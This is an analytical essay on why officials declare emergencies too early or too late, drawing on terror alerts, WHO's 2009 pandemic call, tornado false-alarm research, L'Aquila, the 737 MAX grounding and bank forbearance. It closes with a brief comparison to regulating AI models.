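In March 2002 the US government introduced a public five-level scale of terrorist threat, from green (low) to red (severe). Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, wrote in his memoir that Attorney General John Ashcroft urged raising the alert level after a new video of Osama bin Laden appeared just before the 2004 presidential election. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld supported Ashcroft. Ridge objected, and the level did not change. He wrote that he had wondered whether the request was about security or politics.

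Ridge's suspicion isn't evidence of his colleagues' motives, which they defended. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2009) argued that the video was already front-page news, so changing the alert colour would have added little, and that changes in alert level had, if anything, lowered Bush's approval. But even an imaginary reward can tempt officials. Ashcroft and Rumsfeld could have expected an electoral benefit, or they could have been worried about an attack.

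The government raised the national level to orange, the second highest, five times between September 2002 and December 2003, each time for about ten days to a month. It never lowered the level below yellow, the middle of the scale. In August 2006, after British police uncovered a plot to bomb airliners, it raised the level for all commercial flights to at least orange and kept it there until the system ended in 2011.

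Fear of blame explains those years at orange better than electoral advantage does, since they spanned two presidents of different parties. An official who lowered the alert level would have received little thanks, but would have faced severe criticism if an attack had followed.

Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano announced in January 2011 that she was abolishing the colour-coded terrorism alerts because they gave people too little practical information. Alerts under the replacement system describe a threat and expire on a set date unless officials extend them. Under the old system, officials had to take the risk of ending an alert themselves.

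### Emergency powers

In many countries a state of emergency lets the government rule by decree, restrict movement or suspend some rights. About nine in ten constitutions provide for one, according to the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, who have compared these provisions across countries. They analyse the decision to declare an emergency by weighing its benefits to the government, such as the powers it would gain, against its drawbacks, such as having to win approval from parliament or another body.

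*Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) found that more people died in natural disasters of similar severity in countries with stronger emergency powers. If those powers helped governments to rescue people, there should have been fewer deaths. The effect was worse where declaring an emergency was easier. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for increasing their power.

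Other explanations are possible because countries were not assigned their constitutions at random. A country with weak public services or frequent unrest might both lose more people in an earthquake and give its leaders stronger emergency powers. The death toll also doesn't show whether a particular declaration was unwarranted, because a government can misuse its powers during a genuine emergency.

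COVID-19 confronted most governments with a similar threat within a few weeks. About half of them declared a state of emergency in 2020, but whether a government declared one is a poor guide to how much power it took. Germany, for example, imposed restrictions under its infection-control law without using the emergency provisions in its constitution.

Hungary shows how a justified emergency can become a lasting source of power. In March 2020 its parliament allowed Viktor Orbán's government to rule by decree with no fixed end date. Parliament ended this in June, but the government declared another pandemic emergency in November. In May 2022, days before that emergency was due to expire, the government declared a new one over the war in Ukraine. The virus and the war were both real, so the stronger criticism is about how broad the powers were and how long the government kept them.

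### Did WHO exaggerate the 2009 influenza pandemic?

In April 2009 a new H1N1 influenza virus appeared in Mexico and the United States. WHO's Margaret Chan declared the first PHEIC on 25 April. On 11 June she raised WHO's separate influenza alert to phase 6, the pandemic level. By then 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 confirmed cases.

The second decision had commercial consequences because some governments had contracts to buy vaccines if WHO declared a pandemic. The disease proved mild for most people, and many doses went unused. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated about 6 million people. Critics suspected that WHO had exaggerated the threat to benefit drug companies.

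One accusation was that WHO had changed the definition of a pandemic. Until early May 2009, WHO stated on one of its web pages that a pandemic would cause enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses. It then removed that wording and said it had never been part of the formal criteria, which concerned how widely a virus was spreading. WHO's new guidance, which experts had begun drafting in 2007, required community outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region and another country in a different region. The virus met that standard in June. WHO's descriptions of a pandemic were inconsistent, but nobody has established that it altered the criteria to fit this virus.

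In June 2010, Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the BMJ, a medical journal, that drug companies had paid some of the scientists who helped prepare WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic vaccines and antiviral drugs. WHO had not disclosed these ties in the guidance. Until the pandemic was over, it also kept secret the names of the Emergency Committee members advising Chan, saying that this protected them from outside pressure.

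The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of legislators from across the continent, criticised the secrecy the same month and accused health authorities of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. Wolfgang Wodarg, the German doctor and politician whose motion had prompted its inquiry, had called H1N1 a false pandemic.

In 2011, a review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, found no evidence of malfeasance and no evidence that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's decisions. But it criticised WHO for having no consistent measure of severity, for failing to acknowledge that some of the criticism was reasonable, and for the prolonged secrecy about the Emergency Committee's members.

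WHO convened the review itself, and the review's failure to find improper influence doesn't prove there was none. But the critics haven't produced evidence that a company's money changed Chan's decision. The payments establish only a possible motive, and WHO's secrecy made it harder to check whether that motive affected the decision.

The claim that the pandemic itself was false is much weaker. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but most people who die of influenza are never tested. Researchers led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that the virus killed about 284,000 people in its first year (plausible range about 152,000 to 575,000). An ordinary influenza season kills a similar number, but mainly older people, whereas about 80% of those who died in the pandemic were under 65.

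### Judging the decision on the evidence at the time

Whether Chan inflated the threat depends on what she knew in 2009, not on the later death toll. In late April, doctors in Mexico were reporting severe pneumonia in young adults, and nobody knew how many mild cases they were missing. Declaring a PHEIC on that evidence was sound. In May, Christophe Fraser and colleagues estimated in the journal Science that about 0.4% of infected people in Mexico had died. The estimate was very uncertain, but it made the virus look about as severe as the 1957 pandemic virus, which killed more than a million people worldwide.

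Chan's decision in June is more open to criticism, because by then the disease looked milder in many countries. She acknowledged this and described the pandemic as moderate in severity. Under WHO's written criteria, she couldn't withhold the pandemic label for that reason, and earlier pandemics had become deadlier in later waves. The main faults were a scale that measured only spread and contracts that tied the top level to buying vaccine for a severe pandemic.

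Some of the vaccine went unused partly because governments ordered it when experts expected most people to need two doses. Trials in September 2009 later indicated that one was enough for most adults. The criticism may still have made WHO's officials more cautious about later declarations.

Judging a declaration by the evidence available at the time can count against the leader who made it. Suppose assessors tell a president that a storm caused only minor damage, which the state can easily afford to repair, but he declares a disaster because an election is near. He has inflated the emergency, even if a second storm arrives a week later and the disaster aid turns out to be useful.

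## What false alarms do to the public and to officials

Even officials with good instruments and no wish to exaggerate will raise many false alarms, because disasters are rare. People may then stop responding to warnings, or officials may become reluctant to issue them.

### Why most warnings of rare events are false

Suppose a monitoring system checks 10,000 situations, of which 100 are real emergencies. It detects 90% of the emergencies and raises false alarms in 5% of the other situations. That makes 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct.

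Even a better system, one that wrongly fired on only 1% of harmless situations, would produce more false alarms than true ones. If emergencies were ten times rarer, only about 2% of the original system's alarms would be right. At the original emergency rate, the chance that five of that system's alarms in a row are all false is about 43%, so people who remember only a handful of warnings may never have seen one come true.

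Each of these alarms means a 15% chance of a real emergency, so an official with a threshold probability of 10% should still act on every one. But that threshold is based on a needless declaration doing 1 unit of damage. If it does another unit by making people ignore later warnings, the threshold rises to 2/11, or about 18%, and the official should no longer act on the system's alarms alone. The right decision can therefore depend on whether alarm fatigue is real and how large it is.

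### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. The National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analysed more than 20,000 tornadoes that struck the continental United States between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false, after controlling for factors such as the tornado's strength. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. Simmons and Sutter had no data on how people responded to the warnings, so their results are only indirect evidence that false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings.

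Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by telephone in 17 places within about a month of severe weather. People in counties where a larger share of warnings had been false were less likely to have protected themselves. The researchers estimated that a false-alarm ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing.

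These people did not seem to know how common false alarms were. About 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false. Their ratings also didn't predict how they acted. Only 11% of the sample responded, and the study covered 17 places, so a few unusual counties could have produced the result. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the findings.

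In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) did not find that false alarms made people less likely to respond to tornado warnings. They surveyed 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States through four online surveys. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of local tornado warnings were false alarms, but the actual rate in their counties averaged about 87%. The actual rate did not predict whether respondents reported taking action after a warning, though those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report doing so. Asked how they would react to a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to later warnings, and 38% said they would second-guess them.

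The two surveys are hard to reconcile, but Lim and colleagues were less able to detect an effect. About 30% of their respondents lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false, which left little variation to study. They also relied on people's memories of past tornadoes, whereas Trainor and colleagues asked about a warning from the previous few weeks. People who perceived more false alarms also acted more often, but acting may have led them to perceive more false alarms, since someone who goes down to the basement every time has more chances to notice that nothing happened.

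But it is unclear why people would respond less, as Trainor and colleagues found, if they don't know that their county has many false alarms. Counties with many false alarms may differ in other ways, such as having weaker or briefer tornadoes. In an online survey reported in *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015), residents of areas with more false alarms did perceive more of them. People who perceived more false alarms trusted the Weather Service less, and people with less trust said they were less willing to respond in future. Missed tornadoes also reduced trust, so a weather service that cut false alarms simply by warning less often would lose some of the trust it gained.

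### An experiment with road salt

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) assigned false alarms to people at random, which surveys can't do. Students at the University of Washington played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and not salting on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

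*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) reports an experiment with 354 students. A computer aid recommended salting roads whenever the chance of freezing reached a set level, which differed between groups, and a control group received no advice. The number of missed freezes in the table is calculated from LeClerc's figures, which include 18 freezing nights out of 60.

| Aid recommends salting at | Recommendations | False alarms | Freezes missed | Average trust (1 to 6) |
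|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 |

Students trusted the forecasts more when there were fewer false alarms, and those with the most false alarms followed the advice less than the 20% and 30% groups did. This cry-wolf effect was real but moderate. Reducing false alarms from 64% to 60% did not significantly change how often students followed the advice or how good their decisions were, and it tripled the number of missed freezes. The 40% group trusted the forecasts most but followed the advice least closely.

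Some students in each group also saw the probability of freezing. Seeing it improved their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice more than reducing false alarms did. A manager who knows that the chance of freezing is 25% has less reason to feel misled when the night turns out mild.

The game was well suited to produce distrust because students paid for each false alarm, found out immediately, and did this 60 times in one sitting. Most people receive far fewer disaster warnings, and nobody officially tells them afterwards when a tornado warning was false.

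### Recent evidence from Japan and Ukraine

Studies of Japanese flood warnings are just as divided. Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties*, found that places with higher false-alarm ratios had more deaths, injuries and property losses in the 2018 floods. They studied 127 municipalities but had ratios only for the four prefectures, so their data include just four different values of the ratio. The ratios also came from warnings during the same floods, so they had to assume that earlier warnings had been about as accurate.

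Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues surveyed 997 residents of Kyushu, a flood-prone region, for *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* (2026). People who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate, though the effect was weaker among those who felt pleased or at ease when a flood didn't come. As in the American telephone survey, people's perceptions had no significant relationship to the actual false alarm ratio. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* (Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi, 2025) found that perceived false alarms had no significant effect on protective actions among 419 residents of Chiba, near Tokyo, during a 2023 storm.

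The largest study, *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, used location data from 17 million mobile devices to track how people moved after more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. People sought shelter quickly at first, but their response weakened over time. The study estimates that 8–15% of the casualties in later periods could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first.

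Ukrainians responded least to alerts when they had been living under a prolonged state of emergency. Their declining response did not seem to come from learning how accurate the alerts were. Constant alerts may therefore wear people out even when the danger is real, and if so, more accurate alerts would only partly solve the problem.

### Why hospitals are a poor comparison

The most familiar examples of alarm fatigue come from hospitals. According to *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, alarms in an intensive care unit can sound hundreds of times a day, and only 10–20% need a clinical response. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a survey in which 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to alarms being silenced or ignored.

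WHO declared eight international emergencies between 2009 and 2024. A nurse can hear far more alarms than that in one shift. Those alarms are automatic and nearly identical, and they interrupt other urgent work, so a nurse can get used to them without forming any opinion about whether they are reliable. A national declaration comes with an explanation, days of news coverage and usually a public argument, so people are more likely to judge it on its merits.

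Even rare false alarms can do harm. People may remember a single mistaken national emergency for decades, while a nurse forgets most false alarms by the end of the shift. Local sirens fall somewhere in between. In Carnation, Washington, a siren meant to warn of a dam failure went off falsely eight times in four years. One resident told Nautilus that if it sounded again, she would wait to find out whether the danger was real.

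### Swine flu, 1976

Officials can lose their jobs for raising a false alarm. In early 1976 an influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. It resembled the virus that scientists believed had caused the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, director of the US Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended vaccinating the whole country. In his memo he called a widespread outbreak a "strong possibility" but gave no probability. President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March.

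No pandemic came. Health workers had vaccinated more than 40 million people by December, when the government suspended the programme after reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. In February 1977 Joseph Califano, President Carter's new health secretary, dismissed Sencer.

Califano then commissioned a review from Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg (Fineberg chaired the inquiry into WHO's handling of the 2009 pandemic decades later). They criticised officials for treating whether to make the vaccine and whether to use it as one decision. The government could have stockpiled doses and begun vaccinating only if the virus appeared somewhere else. In their view, Sencer was right to take the virus seriously, but he and his colleagues should have planned when to reconsider.

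It isn't clear that Sencer's dismissal made anyone more cautious. As New York City's health commissioner in the early 1980s, he faced accusations of doing too little about AIDS, but there is no good evidence that the 1976 vaccination campaign was the reason. In 2006 he and a former colleague wrote that when lives are at stake, overreacting is better than underreacting. The memory of 1976 did not deter the US government from buying vaccine for another national campaign in 2009.

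### Guadeloupe and Nevado del Ruiz

In July 1976 La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, began a series of steam explosions. Scientists disagreed publicly about whether a much more dangerous eruption of magma would follow. In August the authorities ordered about 73,000 people to leave, and they kept most of them away for more than three months. The magma eruption never happened, but the long evacuation badly damaged the local economy.

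Haroun Tazieff, a volcanologist who had said there was no such danger, was the one who lost his post. Claude Allègre, who had supported the evacuation, removed him as head of volcanology at the Paris institute that Allègre directed. After a false alarm, who has the power to assign blame can matter more than who was wrong.

Nine years later, officials in Colombia faced a similar decision over Nevado del Ruiz, a volcano that had been restless for about a year. In October 1985 scientists released a map showing that mudflows could reach the town of Armero, and critics called it alarmist. The volcano erupted on the evening of 13 November. The mudflows took more than two hours to reach Armero, but most people were still at home because there had been no effective evacuation. About 23,000 people died in the disaster.

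In 1990 the volcanologist Barry Voight reconstructed the decisions and concluded that the authorities had been unwilling to accept the economic and political damage of an early evacuation or a false alarm. The case is unusually strong evidence that officials were cautious about evacuating, because they had a hazard map and still had time to act after the eruption began. Poor communications and a lack of monitoring equipment also contributed. Guadeloupe had shown how expensive an unnecessary evacuation could be, but there is little direct evidence that it influenced the Colombian officials, who had their own reasons to fear emptying a prosperous farming town for weeks.

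### L'Aquila, 2009

In the Italian city of L'Aquila, the fear of a false alarm led officials to reassure people when they should have admitted uncertainty. Small tremors had shaken the area for months by March 2009. Late that month Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician who was predicting earthquakes from radon measurements, warned of a damaging earthquake near Sulmona, a town to the south-east. It didn't happen, and the authorities reported him to the police for spreading alarm.

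Italy's civil protection agency called a meeting of its expert risk commission in L'Aquila on 31 March. In a phone call that investigators recorded, the agency's head, Guido Bertolaso, described the meeting as a media operation to calm the public. Before the meeting, his deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer that the tremors were favourable because they released energy, an idea that seismologists reject. He also agreed when the interviewer suggested that people should relax with a glass of wine.

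A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck six days later and killed 309 people. Some families said relatives who usually went outside after a tremor had stayed in bed because of the official reassurance. In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the six experts in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld that decision in 2015.

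Declaring an emergency might not have been right. Thomas van Stiphout, Stefan Wiemer and Warner Marzocchi calculated in 2010 that the probability of a large earthquake had been too low to justify evacuating the city. Officials could have said that a large earthquake was unlikely but more likely than usual, and that people in weak buildings had reason to be careful. Instead, they downplayed the risk to counter somebody else's false alarm.

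The convictions may have made officials more willing to issue warnings. In January 2013, three months after the first verdict, civil protection officials warned of possible further shocks in Garfagnana, Tuscany, and thousands of people spent a night away from their homes. No damaging earthquake followed. One episode can't establish that the trial caused the warning, but it is consistent with the expectation that officials try to avoid the kind of mistake that was most recently punished.

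### Did criticism over 2009 slow WHO in 2014?

Many commentators have suggested that WHO was slow to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014 because critics had accused it of exaggerating the 2009 influenza pandemic. Margaret Chan decided whether to declare an emergency in both cases. Keiji Fukuda, who helped write the June 2014 memo advising her against a declaration over Ebola, had defended WHO's handling of influenza before the Council of Europe in 2010.

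The leaked messages, however, mention diplomatic and economic worries, not a fear of being embarrassed again. Chan had also declared an international emergency over polio in May 2014, three months before she declared one over Ebola, so she wasn't avoiding all declarations. But polio was a safer choice, because the world was already trying to eradicate it and few people would have accused her of inventing the threat.

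The 2009 criticism may have added to Chan's caution in 2014, but the diplomatic and economic concerns are better documented and explain much of the delay without it. WHO's later decisions also don't consistently fit the idea that it was reacting to the last round of criticism. After being blamed for delay over Ebola, Chan declared an emergency in February 2016 over birth defects that scientists suspected, but had not yet proved, were linked to the Zika virus. That fits, but WHO then took 350 days to declare an emergency over Ebola in eastern Congo.

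### Which effect has better support

There is far more data on public fatigue, but the findings conflict and mostly concern warnings that people receive often. They are good evidence for a modest effect when alarms are frequent, but they provide little evidence on whether people would ignore a national emergency because the previous one, years earlier, was a false alarm.

Most evidence of official caution comes from individual disasters, which researchers tend to study because something went wrong. Tornado forecasting is a broader test. After criticism of false alarms, American forecasters began requiring stronger evidence before issuing a warning, and the share of tornadoes they warned about fell from 75% to 58%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017). Their forecasting skill had not declined. Lim and colleagues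 also note that false alarms and detections had both fallen since 2012 because of a greater emphasis on avoiding false alarms.

The forecasters may have been right to change. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit, given the deaths he and Sutter had linked to them. But the change shows that concern about false alarms can alter a whole agency's decisions. Together with Nevado del Ruiz, it makes official caution a better-supported explanation than public fatigue for late declarations of rare emergencies, even though public fatigue has been measured more often.

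Officials can also hesitate to issue warnings because they believe the public is tiring of them, whether or not it is. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC, 2025) lists warning fatigue as a factor in deciding when to issue a warning, and says officials may need to weigh it against the consequences of missed alerts. Officials who overestimate how quickly people lose patience will set the threshold for warnings too high, even if they don't fear for their careers.

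## Regulators and products that an economy depends on

When officials suspect that a product is dangerous, declaring an emergency usually means telling people to stop using it. If the product is commercially important, the manufacturer immediately loses sales, its customers may have no substitute, and the country may lose jobs, exports and tax revenue. Officials also depend on the manufacturer for much of what they know about the fault, as Japan's nuclear regulator depended on the operator of the Fukushima plant.

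Many of these losses fall on the public. An official who hesitates to ground an airliner or close a large bank may be weighing those losses correctly or protecting a company, and outsiders cannot always tell which.

### The second 737 MAX crash

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS reacted to false readings from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the plane's nose down. By March investigators knew this about the first crash but not about the second.

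China ordered its airlines to ground all 96 of their MAX 8s on 11 March, and Indonesia said it would stop flights the next day, Fortune (2019) reported. By the end of 12 March, Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, Britain, France, Germany and Ireland had also grounded the plane, as had the European Union's aviation agency across its region. New Zealand, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates followed on 13 March. Allies such as Britain and Australia normally accepted the judgement of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so Fortune (2019) called their decisions a break with convention.

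The FAA, which had certified the plane, kept it flying. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA told other regulators on 11 March that it had no data from which to draw conclusions. On the evening of 12 March its acting head, Dan Elwell, said a review had found "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for a grounding. He added that no other country's regulator had supplied data that would justify one.

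Boeing supplied the evidence that changed the FAA's mind. On the morning of 13 March, company staff called Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, and showed him an overlay of the two flights' paths. They also told him that a part found in the wreckage showed the wing flaps had been retracted. MCAS works only when the flaps are retracted, so this made it a plausible cause. Bahrami told congressional investigators that he then walked to Elwell's office and said the fleet had to be grounded. The FAA issued the order at 3 p.m., also citing newly refined satellite data.

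### Was the FAA right to wait?

In 2023 the Transportation Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, reviewed the decision. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that FAA officials said they had wanted more detailed data first, and that the inspector general found support for this in their emails from 10 to 13 March. It also reports that early information about the Ethiopian plane's configuration had suggested that MCAS might not be involved, which gave officials some reason to doubt that the crashes were connected. The inspector general concluded that the FAA's wait "aligned with its typical processes", but the same review called those processes outdated (CNN, 2023).

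Canada's behaviour also supports the FAA. Its transport minister, Marc Garneau, at first refused to ground the plane and said he wouldn't hesitate to fly on it. He changed his mind on 13 March, shortly before the FAA did, and he too cited new data, according to Travelweek's *Boeing and the worldwide grounding of the 737 Max*. Canada had much less at stake in Boeing's success than the United States. The countries that acted first aren't perfectly neutral comparisons, since European regulators oversee Airbus, Boeing's main rival, and China was developing a competing airliner.

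But some FAA engineers in Seattle had recommended a grounding because the two accidents looked alike. Airliner Watch (2023) reported that one engineer drafted an analysis putting the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's standard. Nobody finished or formally reviewed the analysis, because detailed flight data were missing. An FAA official told NBC San Diego that the analysis suggested a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days if nothing changed.

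If that risk was spread evenly, a three-day wait carried about a 1.4% chance of another crash. The true figure was lower, because other countries were grounding their planes and US airlines flew only 74 of the world's 387. Still, grounding those 74 planes temporarily would have cost the country little, and the FAA could have lifted the order within days if the evidence had pointed elsewhere. The FAA waited for proof that the crashes were related, although two similar crashes of a new model in under five months were already good reason for suspicion.

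Political pressure may have affected the timing of the grounding, but the evidence is thin. The 737 MAX produced nearly a third of Boeing's operating profit. Boeing's chief executive defended the plane in a call with President Trump during those three days, and Trump then announced the grounding before the FAA issued its order. No investigation produced a message in which an FAA official gave Boeing's finances as a reason to wait.

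### Five months with a known fault

The three-day wait turned out to be harmless, unlike the FAA's earlier decision to let the MAX keep flying after the Lion Air crash. In a December 2018 risk analysis, the FAA estimated that the fault, if not fixed, could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. That estimate covered decades of flying by a much larger fleet, and the FAA had already reminded pilots how to respond to the malfunction. It allowed flights to continue while Boeing rewrote the software.

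Boeing strongly influenced how the FAA understood the danger. In January 2019 the company wrote that MCAS did not affect "pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety" and proposed the lightest available form of training, in which pilots only read written material. The FAA replied on 1 March that it had doubts but would evaluate the proposal, and scheduled simulator tests for 13 March, which turned out to be the day of the grounding. Meanwhile, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had drafted a review of MCAS that found the company had broken no rules.

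The FAA already depended on Boeing when the plane was being designed. Under a long-standing programme, the agency authorises some Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf, because it lacks the staff and specialised knowledge to do it all itself. At a meeting in 2012, Boeing showed FAA officials 482 slides about the new plane, and only two lines mentioned MCAS, according to Insurance Journal (2020). In a 2021 report, the inspector general found that both sides had followed the established process but that the FAA had seriously misunderstood MCAS, as HSToday reported. According to The Columbian, Boeing's engineers had done most of the work to prove that the plane met the rules, and had not revealed critical details.

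The House committee called the result regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator had come to serve the industry it was supposed to control. Democratic staff wrote that report, but the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee was also severe, finding that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

Capture and ignorance call for different remedies, though. Replacing an official who sides with Boeing addresses capture, but an honest official who learns about MCAS from two lines in 482 slides needs better information. There is more evidence of ignorance, at least before the Lion Air crash, and that problem has outlasted the officials involved. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that these processes were still not effective.

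### Leniency towards failing banks

Bank failures, unlike airliner groundings, are common enough to study statistically. A bank whose debts exceed its assets can stay open for years by using new deposits to pay old ones, so it often fails only when the government decides to close it or take it over. Letting a troubled firm continue in the hope that it recovers is called regulatory forbearance.

A 2005 study by the economists Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç covered the ten largest commercial banks in each of 21 emerging-market countries from 1994 to 2000. Governments took over or closed 40 of the 164 private banks (about 24%), and were much less likely to do so before an election than after one. The failed banks had been losing an average of 1.9% of their assets a year, which suggests that many had been in trouble for several years before governments acted.

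Brown and Dinç, in *Too Many to Fail?* (2011), used the same data to test whether governments also hold back when the rest of the banking system is weak. After allowing for each bank's own finances, the rate at which governments took over or closed surviving banks was 15–40% higher when the country's other banks were relatively healthy (at the 75th percentile) than when they were relatively weak (at the 25th). If the other banks' weakness only reflected a weak economy, takeovers and closures should have been more common when those banks were weak.

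Officials were more lenient toward larger banks and where the government had a large budget deficit. A government short of money has a reason to postpone paying for a rescue. Brown and Dinç found no sign that officials delayed because other banks had lent to the failing one, which would have been a better reason, but their yearly figures were poorly suited to detecting overnight loans. They also counted only takeovers and closures, so their data omit quiet government loans to banks.

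In *Elections, political competition and bank failure* (2014), Liu and Ngo tested the election effect in the United States, where states elect governors in different years. They estimated that a bank was about 45% less likely to fail in the year before an election for governor. The pattern varies in their raw counts for 1934 to 2012.

| Bank failures | Year before election | Year after election |
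|---|---|---|
| Outside financial crises | 236 | 386 |
| – bank closed | 154 | 339 |
| – bank kept open with federal help | 82 | 47 |
| During financial crises | 705 | 577 |

Outside crises, officials closed fewer banks and rescued more before elections. This pattern disappeared in crisis years, perhaps because politicians could blame the crisis, or because the banks were too weak to keep open.

The estimated effect was about the same size for banks chartered by states and banks chartered by the federal government. This weakens the link to governors, who should have more influence over state-chartered banks, though the estimate for federally chartered banks was too imprecise to be statistically significant. Liu and Ngo also included the weakness of other banks in their model and found no clear effect across all American banks, so the 2011 result may not apply everywhere.

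The evidence from Russia is mixed. *The politics of bank failures in Russia* (Fungáčová, Karas and colleagues, 2022) covers more than 700 bank failures between 2002 and 2020 and finds fewer in the year before presidential elections. But the drop was not largest among the banks whose failure would have embarrassed the government most, although it should have been if politics was the reason.

In January 2009 US regulators tried to seize AmTrust, a savings bank in Cleveland that had missed a deadline to raise capital. A local congressman and the city's mayor persuaded the Treasury and the White House to stop them. Regulators seized AmTrust 11 months later, after its equity had shrunk by $667 million in a year. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund $2 billion, some of which would have been lost even without the delay.

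Forbearance isn't always a mistake. Supervisors can accurately predict most bank failures, according to *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), so they usually don't delay out of ignorance. The paper also found that stricter supervision led to faster closures and smaller losses for the insurance fund, but could reduce lending to businesses and households. In the model in *Bank Capital Forbearance* (Martynova, Perotti and Suarez, 2019), supervisors want to threaten weak banks with intervention, but a bank that expects them to back down has less reason to repair its finances.

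### When importance leads to faster action

A product's importance raises both the damage from a needless declaration and the harm that a necessary one avoids. In the earlier example, these were 1 and 9 units, and the threshold probability was 10%. Multiplying only the damage by five raises the threshold to 5/14, or about 36%. Multiplying both by five leaves it at 10%. Multiplying only the avoidable harm by five lowers it to about 2%, and officials should then act sooner than they would for a minor product.

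A product's economic importance is most likely to delay regulators when stopping the product would immediately hurt identifiable people, while the harm from continuing is uncertain and distant. Delay is even more likely when the product lacks substitutes or its manufacturer holds most of the evidence. Banks meet several of these conditions, because closing one causes immediate losses that keeping it open would hide.

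Officials tend to move faster when the failure is visible, could spread quickly and has a ready remedy. In March 2008 US authorities arranged the sale of the investment bank Bear Stearns within days, because they feared that its collapse would bring down others. When a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 of the planes the next day, although nobody had died. The damage was obvious, and an inspection of a few hours could clear each plane to fly. The agency had also faced five years of criticism for its slowness in 2019.

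### How AI models differ

Regulators of AI are in a position much like the FAA's. A developer knows its model better than any outside evaluator does, and a government that wants its companies to lead the world in AI has a reason to believe their reassurances. Businesses that rely on a model for their daily work will complain about losing it as loudly as an airline complains about grounded planes.

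But a company can withdraw a model within hours, and many customers can switch to a rival's, though their software may work less well until they adapt it. An airline that loses its MAXs may wait years for replacements. Withdrawal is also easy to reverse. In June 2026, a US order forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and it restored them within three weeks. If a brief suspension does only 0.1 units of damage instead of 1, the threshold in the example falls from 10% to about 1%. Officials who demand as much proof before suspending a model as the FAA wanted before grounding the MAX would usually wait too long.

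Faults are also more uniform in AI. Every MAX had the same software, but it was dangerous only on a plane with a bad sensor. Even then, one Lion Air crew landed safely after switching off the system that MCAS was driving. Copies of an AI model are identical, so anyone who discovers how to make one misbehave may be able to make them all misbehave at once. A bank supervisor can close one bank and leave the others open, but a flaw in a model is usually present in every copy.

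Rival models can also share a flaw if their developers used similar data and training methods. Customers would then have no safe alternative, and regulators would face the same temptation as a government whose banks are all weak. A company that withdraws a model can shut off access on its own servers, but copies keep running elsewhere if the company has published the model for download or someone has stolen it.

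## How AI companies disclose incidents

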